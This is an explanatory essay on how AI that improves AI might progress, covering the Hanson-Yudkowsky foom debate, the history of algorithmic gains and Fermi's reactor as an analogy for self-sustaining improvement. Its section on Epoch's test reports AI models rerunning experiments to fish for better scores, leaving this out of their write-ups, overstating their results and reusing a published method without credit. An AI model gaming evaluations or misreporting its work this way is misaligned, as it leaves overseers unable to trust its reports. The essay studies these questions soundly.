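# How AI that improves AI might progress: cascades, cycles, insight and returns to intelligence

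## What is the disagreement about AI that improves AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones, with or without human help. The idea dates from the early decades of computing. For most of the time since, people interested in it could only argue about whether the process would speed up gradually, leap ahead within weeks, or fade out after a few rounds. Recursive self-improvement has now become a commercial project. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, as racing to automate AI research.

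*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology since stone tools, such as the hammer a smith uses to make another hammer. Others, including Favaro and Clark (2026), reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Still others mean feedback that accelerates progress, whether or not people take part. Under the first definition, recursive self-improvement is thousands of years old. Under the second, it begins only when AI can improve itself without human researchers. Under the third, we can tell whether it is happening only by measuring whether feedback is accelerating progress.

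The definition above covers only AI, allows for human help, and leaves open whether progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, although Cunningham and colleagues reserve that phrase for capability that becomes infinite in finite time.

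### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

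The word "unquestionably" hides a gap in the argument, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rebuilt step by step in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Because it is the better designer, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so intelligence keeps rising. This does not settle how far it rises, because a sequence can increase at every step and still increase very little in total.

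The extra premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether this is true greatly affects how far intelligence can rise. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, as in an example Chalmers gives, each machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the starting point.

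Good's argument requires each improvement to leave the next one at least as easy to make. He accounted for the designers getting better, but not for the possibility that the remaining problems get harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In drug development, one of his examples, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

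That is a difficulty for Good but doesn't refute him, because the chemists of the 2000s were only about as intelligent as those of the 1950s. Good's designers improve with every round, and the drug figures can't show whether that would be enough to keep up. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he still found the proportionality thesis fairly plausible.

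Another problem is how to measure intelligence. Chalmers noted that for any measure on which the argument works, someone can construct a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic scale, on which it fails. "Proportionate" means little until the scale is tied to something that people recognise as intelligence. Economic work on the question starts from the inputs to AI development, which have more natural units.

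### What goes into a better AI model

A present-day AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running the model over a body of data and adjusting them to reduce its errors. Developers can get a better model by using more computing power for training, by supplying more or better data, or by finding better algorithms, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips and data. Finding better algorithms takes people and experiments, and the experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, 10 per cent went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments.

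Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Learning to predict text is only an early stage of development. Estimates that cover every stage range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, so even the current rate of progress is very uncertain.

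The disagreement is about a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others are held fixed. Suppose that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency made models 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability made algorithms improve 0.8 per cent faster. The strength of the whole loop would be the product of the two elasticities, 0.4, so a weak link anywhere weakens the whole loop. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones, either by using up the easy discoveries or by making more discoveries possible. Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on whether all these effects together exceed one.

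### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the amount added keeps rising but, as Thorstad stresses, the percentage rate does not. Talk of "accelerating" progress often confuses these two measures. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage rate also rises. It is singular when the growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model.

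The table below shows how many years each of four quantities takes to reach a given level. All four start at 1 and take one year to double for the first time.

| Level reached | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Faster than exponential: doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
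| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.875 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 3.60 | 1.999998 |

The singular quantity passes every level before the end of the second year. The quantity beside it also outgrows any exponential, but it remains finite at every date. The two are identical up to level 4, so an observer who saw only the first two doublings could not tell which would explode. This is a reason for caution when extrapolating from a short run of data.

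Exponential growth can be very slow. At 2 per cent a year, Thorstad calculates, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. He contrasts this with a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Curves of that type have misled people before. A well-known 1960 study fitted one to historical world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population had been growing extraordinarily fast, but growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

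### The exchange of 2008

The longest argument over how AI that improves AI might progress was between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the institute later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

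Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which picks a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and works on them in secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, he observed, and occasionally a set of them improves together in a rapid "storm", but these storms usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

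Hanson also used a real example. Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong position, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas would have saved the project. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the big ones, and that those usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the mouse helped with only a little of the work of making better computers, and that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

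Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach a point where it could improve itself substantially, and then to "go foom", the debate's term for a fast and local rise in capability. Local meant that one system would far surpass all others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes a summary of his position in which the rise takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He did not insist on that speed, and wrote before the exchange was over that a two-year rise would still be fast enough for his argument.

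Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies and no single inventor takes over the world. In a later restatement, which a critic quotes in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson predicted that the change would come sometime in the next few centuries and take roughly a decade. The world economy might then double every few months, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now. A doubling every three months would be sixty times the present pace.

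### Four questions in one

Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of the foom scenario objected to the claim that it would be "fast", while Hanson objected to the claim that it would be "local". People tend to treat at least four questions as one: whether AI research becomes automated, whether progress accelerates, whether it jumps, and whether one project pulls ahead of the rest. Answering yes to any one of them does not settle the others.

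Automating AI research does not necessarily accelerate it. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable when AI can, without supervision and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. A laboratory with no humans could still slow down if each new idea takes more effort than the last. Acceleration can also begin before full automation, since an AI that speeds up part of the researchers' work already feeds back into progress.

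Whether progress jumps is a separate question from whether it accelerates. Every quantity in the table above, including the singular one, could follow a smooth curve, and progress can jump without any lasting acceleration. For example, if the low-level code for running a model's calculations already achieves 50 per cent of the best possible efficiency, an AI might double that efficiency in a week, leaving nothing more to gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

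Whether one project pulls ahead depends a good deal on what its rivals can copy. Hanson thought leaked information and shared standards had kept the gap between winners and losers fairly small in farming and industry, and he expected the same of the next great change. If he is right, progress could be extremely fast and still reach most competitors at about the same time.

### Five reasons to expect a jump

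In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) based his case for a jump on three "sources of discontinuity", and he added recursion and magic the next day. A cascade is a chain of different improvements in which each makes the next possible or easier. A cycle is a repeatable process that takes its own output as its input. An insight is abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Recursion, in his sense, is feedback in which progress so far sets the speed of further improvement.

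Magic differs from the others because it concerns the limits of the observer. Yudkowsky used the word for abilities that a less intelligent observer could not have foreseen. He wrote that Victorians asked about the future would have talked of flying machines and gigantic engines. A very few visionaries might have suggested space travel, and nobody would have suggested nanotechnology. Yet the people who later surprised them were human too. A gun in human hands is stranger to a wolf than any modern invention would be to a Victorian. If a mind more intelligent than ours set out to improve itself, it would presumably find faster ways than we can imagine, and we would tend to underestimate the size of the jump.

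One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that people are equally bad at predicting which impossible-looking feats will succeed, so past surprises don't support any particular one, and that crackpots use the same defence. Another thought that people making predictions in 1900 would have got some of the limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington, who saw no hope for any theory that contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* had already complained that Yudkowsky kept warning of the unexpected without saying which step in Hanson's reasoning was wrong.

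The objection holds. Someone who knows only that surprises are coming cannot tell whether the next one will speed progress up or slow it down, and so has no reason to expect weeks rather than decades. Magic also requires a mind well beyond the human level, and part of the dispute is whether the early improvements would ever lead to one. At most, it is a reason for wide margins of error around any forecast, including Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. Cascades, cycles and insights are a better basis for argument because all three have left a record in evolution and in the history of technology.

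## Do large jumps come from chains of small improvements or from single insights?

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ enormously. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that a cascade had produced this difference. Chimpanzees can already form some idea of what others are thinking. In the human line, he suggested, this ability led to better models of oneself, which helped to make language possible. Language led to politics, politics rewarded people who could outwit their rivals, and wit then became attractive in a mate. He did not insist on this order, which fossils can hardly reveal. His main point was that humans were set apart by a chain of improvements, each making others possible, rather than by any single one, and that this chain never started in chimpanzees.

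A cascade can look like a jump even when the search for improvements goes on at a steady pace. Suppose a search tries 100 variations a year and one in 1,000 is useful, so it finds one improvement every ten years. Then one of those improvements opens up a region in which one variation in 50 is useful. The same search now finds two improvements a year until it has used up that region. On a graph covering a thousand years, the burst would look like a vertical step. Yudkowsky thought something like this had happened to our ancestors, who "fell up the stairs" because the useful changes lay close together and each led to the next, not because natural selection sped up.

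His other example was farming. Hanson cared about it because the growth rate of the human economy rose roughly a hundredfold when farming began. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. He was more interested in what farming led to. Farmers stayed in one place and traded with the same people repeatedly, so they needed records of who owed what, and those records became writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. He suspected that the step from a hundred farmers who occasionally pondered a subject to one such specialist was bigger than the step from a single hunter-gatherer to those farmers.

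In a comment on the post, Hanson called writing an implausible main cause of the faster growth. He found specialisation more promising, though still hard to see in the evidence. Another reader pointed out that small populations of nomads, with little specialisation, had contributed riding, stirrups and high-quality bows, which doesn't fit Hanson's explanation or the post's very well.

Almost any history can be told as a chain of one thing leading to another, so the cascade theory is useful for forecasting only if someone can say in advance which improvements will set off a long chain. Yudkowsky conceded that this seemed very difficult. He also conceded that the rise of human intelligence is a single case, produced by a process quite unlike human thought. A week later he allowed that the rise of human intelligence might not have been a cascade. There had been time for many separate adaptations,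 but human and chimpanzee brains still have similar overall anatomy, and human tools became much more sophisticated quite abruptly, within the last few tens of thousands of years. Both facts would also fit a brain that needed only one last component.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives another reason for caution in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Evolution favoured animals that survived and bred, and by that standard early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives. Engineers who aim directly at human abilities would probably build human-like but somewhat worse systems before ones that match us. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets groups share inventions, rather than to far better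 individual minds.

### Insights that solve many problems at once

In a cascade, someone or something has to find each improvement separately. An insight removes much of that search. Yudkowsky's main example was calculus, which physicists could apply to one problem after another once they understood it.

He contrasted this with imaginary creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. The ability to add 5 to a number helps them survive, so it spreads. Later they evolve the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. After enough of these special cases, they can handle nearly every sum that matters in their environment, and a mutation that gave them general addition would bring no advantage. They never discover addition, because each step has to bring an immediate advantage. A person who understands what the special cases have in common can skip them.

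Evolution has occasionally produced something close to an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, can make a far wider range of proteins than cells needed when it first evolved, so later adaptations could use it without evolving their own machinery. Yudkowsky thought some kinds of neuron were similar, with general ways of learning that evolution reused for many purposes. Still, he considered human insights more powerful, because people look for ideas related to a good one and can separate the reason it works from the problem that first suggested it.

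This is why he held that insights can cascade but don't quite cycle. One insight can help with the next, as calculus did with mathematical physics, but nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful, then three times. Unlike a factory, which can run the same process every day, a researcher has to find something new every time, and one discovery doesn't guarantee another. Progress that depends on insights should therefore be irregular.

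Yudkowsky predicted from this that programmers who gained an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those who lacked it. He also predicted that AI systems' own progress would jump when they became able to do AI theory, that is, to work out general principles of intelligence for themselves. He later added that an AI would need to be able to rewrite a standard textbook on AI, not just its own code.

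One reader replied that this condition made a sudden surprise less likely. If the break comes only when an AI can rewrite a textbook, and programmers add the necessary skills one at a time, people might have years or decades of warning. The prediction assumes that "doing AI theory" is a single ability that arrives more or less all at once. If an AI became good at running experiments several years before it became good at choosing them, progress would be much more gradual.

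Hanson did not deny that insights exist. He suggested that their scope follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few very broad ones. If so, the disagreement is about how quickly insights become rarer as their value rises, because that determines how much of the total value comes from the few largest. If only a quarter as many insights qualify each time the minimum value doubles, the most valuable 1 per cent supply a tenth of the total value. If slightly under half as many qualify, the top 1 per cent supply about two-thirds.

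### Cities, Cyc and the value of knowing a lot

Hanson had argued from Engelbart's case that he expected small insights to dominate. He extended the argument to cities in a 2010 post, reprinted in his debate volume with Yudkowsky. The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, according to an analysis he cited, mainly because of how the people on it were organised. No one really understands how that organisation works. He imagined geniuses discovering a deep theory of cities, designing a vastly better one, using the profits to improve the theory, and eventually conquering the world. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because a city works well when people get a great many details right. Minds too have parts that depend intricately on one another, so he expected them to improve gradually.

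Details matter in both cities and AI, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that trial and error is much easier with AI. Nobody can build ten thousand copies of New York to find the best street plan, but software developers can do something similar with small AI models.

Hanson's other example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that large programs took too much labour to build and failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat's remedy was to have people write down everyday knowledge in a form a program could use, until the program knew enough to read and learn for itself. He reached this view after building EURISKO, an earlier program that could modify its own rules. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO but thought Cyc was a waste of time. Hanson replied that anyone who rated EURISKO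 so highly should take seriously Lenat's lesson from it, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If Lenat was right, a brilliant new design for a mind would not produce a sudden jump, because the new mind would still have to acquire all that knowledge.

Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in the program with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as before, because its knowledge of bishops consists of how they move, not the word "bishop". Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of it contained no knowledge. Hanson objected that this was not a good test of knowledge, because the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

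Yudkowsky then argued that you could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but you could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. In his view, facts are useless without the underlying machinery to understand them. Hanson pointed out that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not. He did not think anyone knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best place to start.

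The later history of AI favours Yudkowsky on Cyc itself. Hanson expected AI to be able to use Cyc's database before it could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary text, and Cyc never became the general AI that Lenat wanted. Hanson's broader claim has held up better, since those models needed an enormous amount of accumulated human writing. The general learning method that made this writing usable would have achieved little without it.

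### Jumps in past technologies

If single insights often produce large jumps, the jumps should show up in records of technological progress. AI Impacts looked for them by extending the past trend in a measure of performance and checking whether any one advance was far above it. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If engines had been gaining 2 horsepower a year and a new design added 20 at once, that would be a jump of ten years. In a series of ratings for chess programs, AI Impacts found a 2007 jump of a little over five years.

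Jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished the investigation. It also relied on judgement to decide how a past trend would have continued, and an analyst who fits a straight line to an accelerating trend will find jumps that a curve would remove. The five cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many trends AI Impacts searched.

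The method also detects insights more readily than cascades, because it counts a jump only when a single advance moves a measure well above its trend. A cascade of twenty advances, each worth two years of progress, would add up to forty years, but no single advance would reach the threshold. The cascade would appear in the record as a period of faster growth.

AI Impacts also excluded cases in which a measure rises from zero. By its method, the first scooter of a given brand would be an infinite jump in the number of such scooters, which is meaningless. This exclusion matters because Yudkowsky's best examples, such as writing and language, were also the first of their kind. AI Impacts replied that an important new ability should improve something broader that people were already measuring, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a reasonable answer for modern inventions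 with good records, but it's less helpful for writing, whose effects took centuries to appear and came long before anyone kept economic statistics.

AI Impacts also considered the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. If researchers haven't found it yet, its discovery could cause a jump. If deep learning is that algorithm, the remaining progress may depend on more hardware and adjustment, which would traditionally suggest continuous progress. AI Impacts observed that people have discovered many simple things before, and that large jumps are still rare. It would have changed its mind if it had strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

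AI Impacts concluded that it had seen no good reason to think large jumps are more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are very rare, though it called the question open. That low base rate is a sensible starting point for estimating how likely a single insight is to cause a large jump. Records of AI progress are more directly relevant, and researchers can rerun some old methods to see which changes produced the gains.

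### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

By one earlier estimate, language models needed about 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same error.

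Almost every change gave less than a twofold gain, and many gave far less. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gave a total of 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured only 7.9-fold when they combined the changes. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested still left the total below a hundredfold, so most of the supposed 22,000-fold gain was missing at this scale.

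They found much of it by testing models of different sizes. Before 2017, a leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage kept growing with computing power, whereas the smaller improvements to Transformers after 2017 helped about equally at every size.

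Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divided computing power between larger models and more data. Influential advice from 2020 favored larger models too heavily. Work published in 2022 corrected this, and the correction mattered more as budgets grew. The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' estimates from extending their results to 2023 training budgets. Gains multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

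| Change | Reduction in computing power needed | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This result strongly supports the view that a few large ideas account for most of the gain. The total still falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, which might be due to better data, errors in the extrapolation or a long tail of small inventions. But even if small inventions explained the whole shortfall, the two large changes would account for just over 70 per cent of the total.

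The result gives less support to the idea that large insights produce sudden jumps. The 352-fold gain did not arrive all at once in 2017, because the Transformer's advantage grew with computing budgets, which rose about fourfold a year for notable models. Anyone measuring efficiency against an LSTM would have seen steady progress even if researchers had invented nothing more. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. As models of this kind get larger, their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Steady measured progress can therefore come from one large insight whose value increases with scale.

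It also means an important insight can be hard to recognise. A method that will be hundreds of times more valuable than its rivals in a very large model may look only modestly better in a small one, and could even look worse. An AI searching for methods by running experiments on small models might therefore discard the best one it found.

Hanson could fairly reply that the table credits the Transformer with work that many people did. The Transformer's central mechanism, attention, was already used in machine translation, and the 2017 design combined it with several other existing techniques. Researchers then spent years learning how to scale Transformers well. Some of the changes that scored poorly in these experiments save little computing power but make training more stable, which matters because a large training run that breaks down halfway can be wasted. Measuring only the computing power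 saved leaves out this work, which is the sort of detail Hanson had in mind.

The estimate for 2023 also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million adjustable numbers, while leading models by then had hundreds of billions. LSTMs have had far less tuning at scale than Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before models that reason at length became common. It is good evidence that large insights mattered a great deal in that period, but it doesn't give their precise share of the progress, and it can't show that the next decade will be similar.

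### Can AI find the next training method?

Yudkowsky's predicted break depends on AI producing ideas of this kind for itself. The research group Epoch AI tested for this in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a better method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Human researchers had recently published such a method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen their paper. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

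Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, apparently by reusing earlier techniques. Sol's method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for this and excluded some improper gains. The full report by Owen (2026) gives a figure of 2 per cent for Fable 5, which the shorter account treats as no improvement.

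Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. A laboratory that relied on such reports would need people to check them.

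Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea was not enough to match the original result, so the models had trouble both thinking of something new and carrying out the research. This supports Hanson's view that an idea needs a lot of detailed work before it becomes a useful tool.

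Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar pattern in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no model invented a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled techniques already in the research literature. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the existing record on a smaller problem, training an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip, and that the other models tested made only shallow changes.

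Anthropic's description of its models fits these results. In June 2026 the company wrote that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. If Hanson is right about that, AI has already taken on much of the important work. If the next decade instead resembles the one Gundlach and colleagues studied, the largest gains will come from rare changes that AI has not yet shown it can make.

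However, Epoch's test covers only one invention and compares the AI systems with a human success. Most human ideas for new training methods also fail, and few of those failures are published. A team of people with the same budget and instructions might well have found nothing. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving, and think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

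### Why proofs are different

By that same autumn, AI systems were producing major new ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, a problem open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

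Another result came from an unreleased Anthropic model. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, then presented it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026). One of the problems in the paper is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the work must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

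That is a major theoretical discovery because it overturns an assumption behind many other results, but it saves almost no computing power. For a list of a billion numbers, the smaller exponent cuts the work by less than 2 per cent, even if the new method adds no other work. A proof that something is possible can be important however small the improvement, but a new training method has to make models noticeably better or cheaper.

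A proof is also easier to check than a training method. If every step follows, the result is true, and a computer can verify a proof written in a suitable formal language. Training methods have no such test, so researchers have to train models, compare noisy scores, and repeat the experiment to rule out luck. Sol and Fable 5 showed how easily this goes wrong when a model reports only its best runs. And because some methods become much better or worse with scale, even an honest result from a small model may not hold for a large one, whereas a correct proof still holds when applied to a bigger case.

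The successes and failures were also reported differently. Epoch chose one target in advance and published the result whatever it was. An AI company can try its models on hundreds of open problems and announce only the ones they solve, so a run of famous proofs is weak evidence of how often the models fail. However, the network result came from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than both of the models Epoch tested that didn't already know the answer. Newer models may already be better at inventing training methods. To find out, Epoch would need another human invention published too recently for those models to have learned about it.

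## When does a repeated cycle of improvement keep itself going?

After an AI invents a better training method, whether progress continues without outside help depends on how many further improvements that method leads to. Yudkowsky measures this with a term borrowed from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor k, which is the average number of further improvements of equal size that one improvement triggers. The process fades if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

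The idea predates the 2008 debate. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines which build other machines have a critical size. Below it, each generation is cruder than its maker, while above it, each can be more complex, and the process can become "explosive". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the passage in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of programs that change themselves. Von Neumann gave no way to tell which side of the line a given machine is on, whereas physicists could calculate this for a nuclear reactor.

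### Fermi's reactor

In the autumn of 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Some of these escape from the pile, and some split other nuclei. The quantity k is the average number of neutrons from one split nucleus that go on to split another. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rose as the team added layers. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction down, and any one strip was enough to stop it.

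On 2 December the team withdrew the last strip a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. After the final pull it kept rising. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of 1945, gives k as about 1.0006 with all the absorbers removed.

Yudkowsky told this story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* to show that a cycle can produce a sudden jump, even though it seems the least likely place for one because it repeats the same process. At a k of 0.9994, a burst of neutrons halves in about 1,155 generations and eventually dies out, while at 1.0006 it doubles in about the same number and keeps growing until something stops it. A pile of 57 layers behaves very differently from a pile of 56.

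If output grows by a factor of 1.0006 each generation, it doubles in about 1,155 generations (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006). In Yudkowsky's account, the pile doubled its output every two minutes, so each generation took roughly a tenth of a second (120 seconds ÷ 1,155).

That is very slow for a nuclear reaction. Fission releases nearly all its neutrons instantly, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission about a thousandth of a second later. If every neutron did this, the reaction would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds, or a hundred times in those two minutes. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come from unstable fragments of the split nuclei, which release them some 13 seconds later on average. Averaged over all the neutrons, this delay adds about 0.08 seconds to a generation, which is most of the tenth of a second that a generation takes.

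The delayed neutrons gave Fermi time to react. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction needs them to grow, which slows its growth. Above that level, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and it grows far too fast for anyone to control by moving a strip by hand. Smyth writes that the delayed neutrons made it relatively easy to hold the pile steady. With one strip a centimetre beyond the critical position, the output took about four hours to double.

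Accounts differ on how long the first run lasted. Yudkowsky gives 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings and a 16,000-fold rise. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes. At the same rate, the output would have risen less than fivefold in that time. The longer figure may include the approach to the critical point, since Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* reports that the team achieved the reaction at the end of 28 minutes.

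On either account, the reactor illustrates a threshold better than it illustrates a sudden leap. Crossing k = 1 changed the long-run outcome, but the output still rose slowly at first. An AI project with the same k and a generation time of six months would need nearly 600 years before a round brought twice the gain of the first.

### How much a fading cycle gains

Suppose the first improvement brings a gain of 1 and every later gain is k times the one before. The total is

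S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the first term is k times the whole sum S, so S = 1 + kS, which gives S = 1/(1 − k). This holds only when k is below 1; otherwise the sum grows without limit.

The formula explains why Fermi's count kept levelling off. Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own. At a k of 0.99, each of these starts a chain that totals 100 neutrons on average, and at 0.999 it totals 1,000. Each pull on the cadmium strip raised k, and with it the level at which the count would settle.

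Yudkowsky's example from software was an optimising compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Running such a compiler on its own code produces a faster compiler. A second pass normally produces the same result as the first, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations, so its k is zero.

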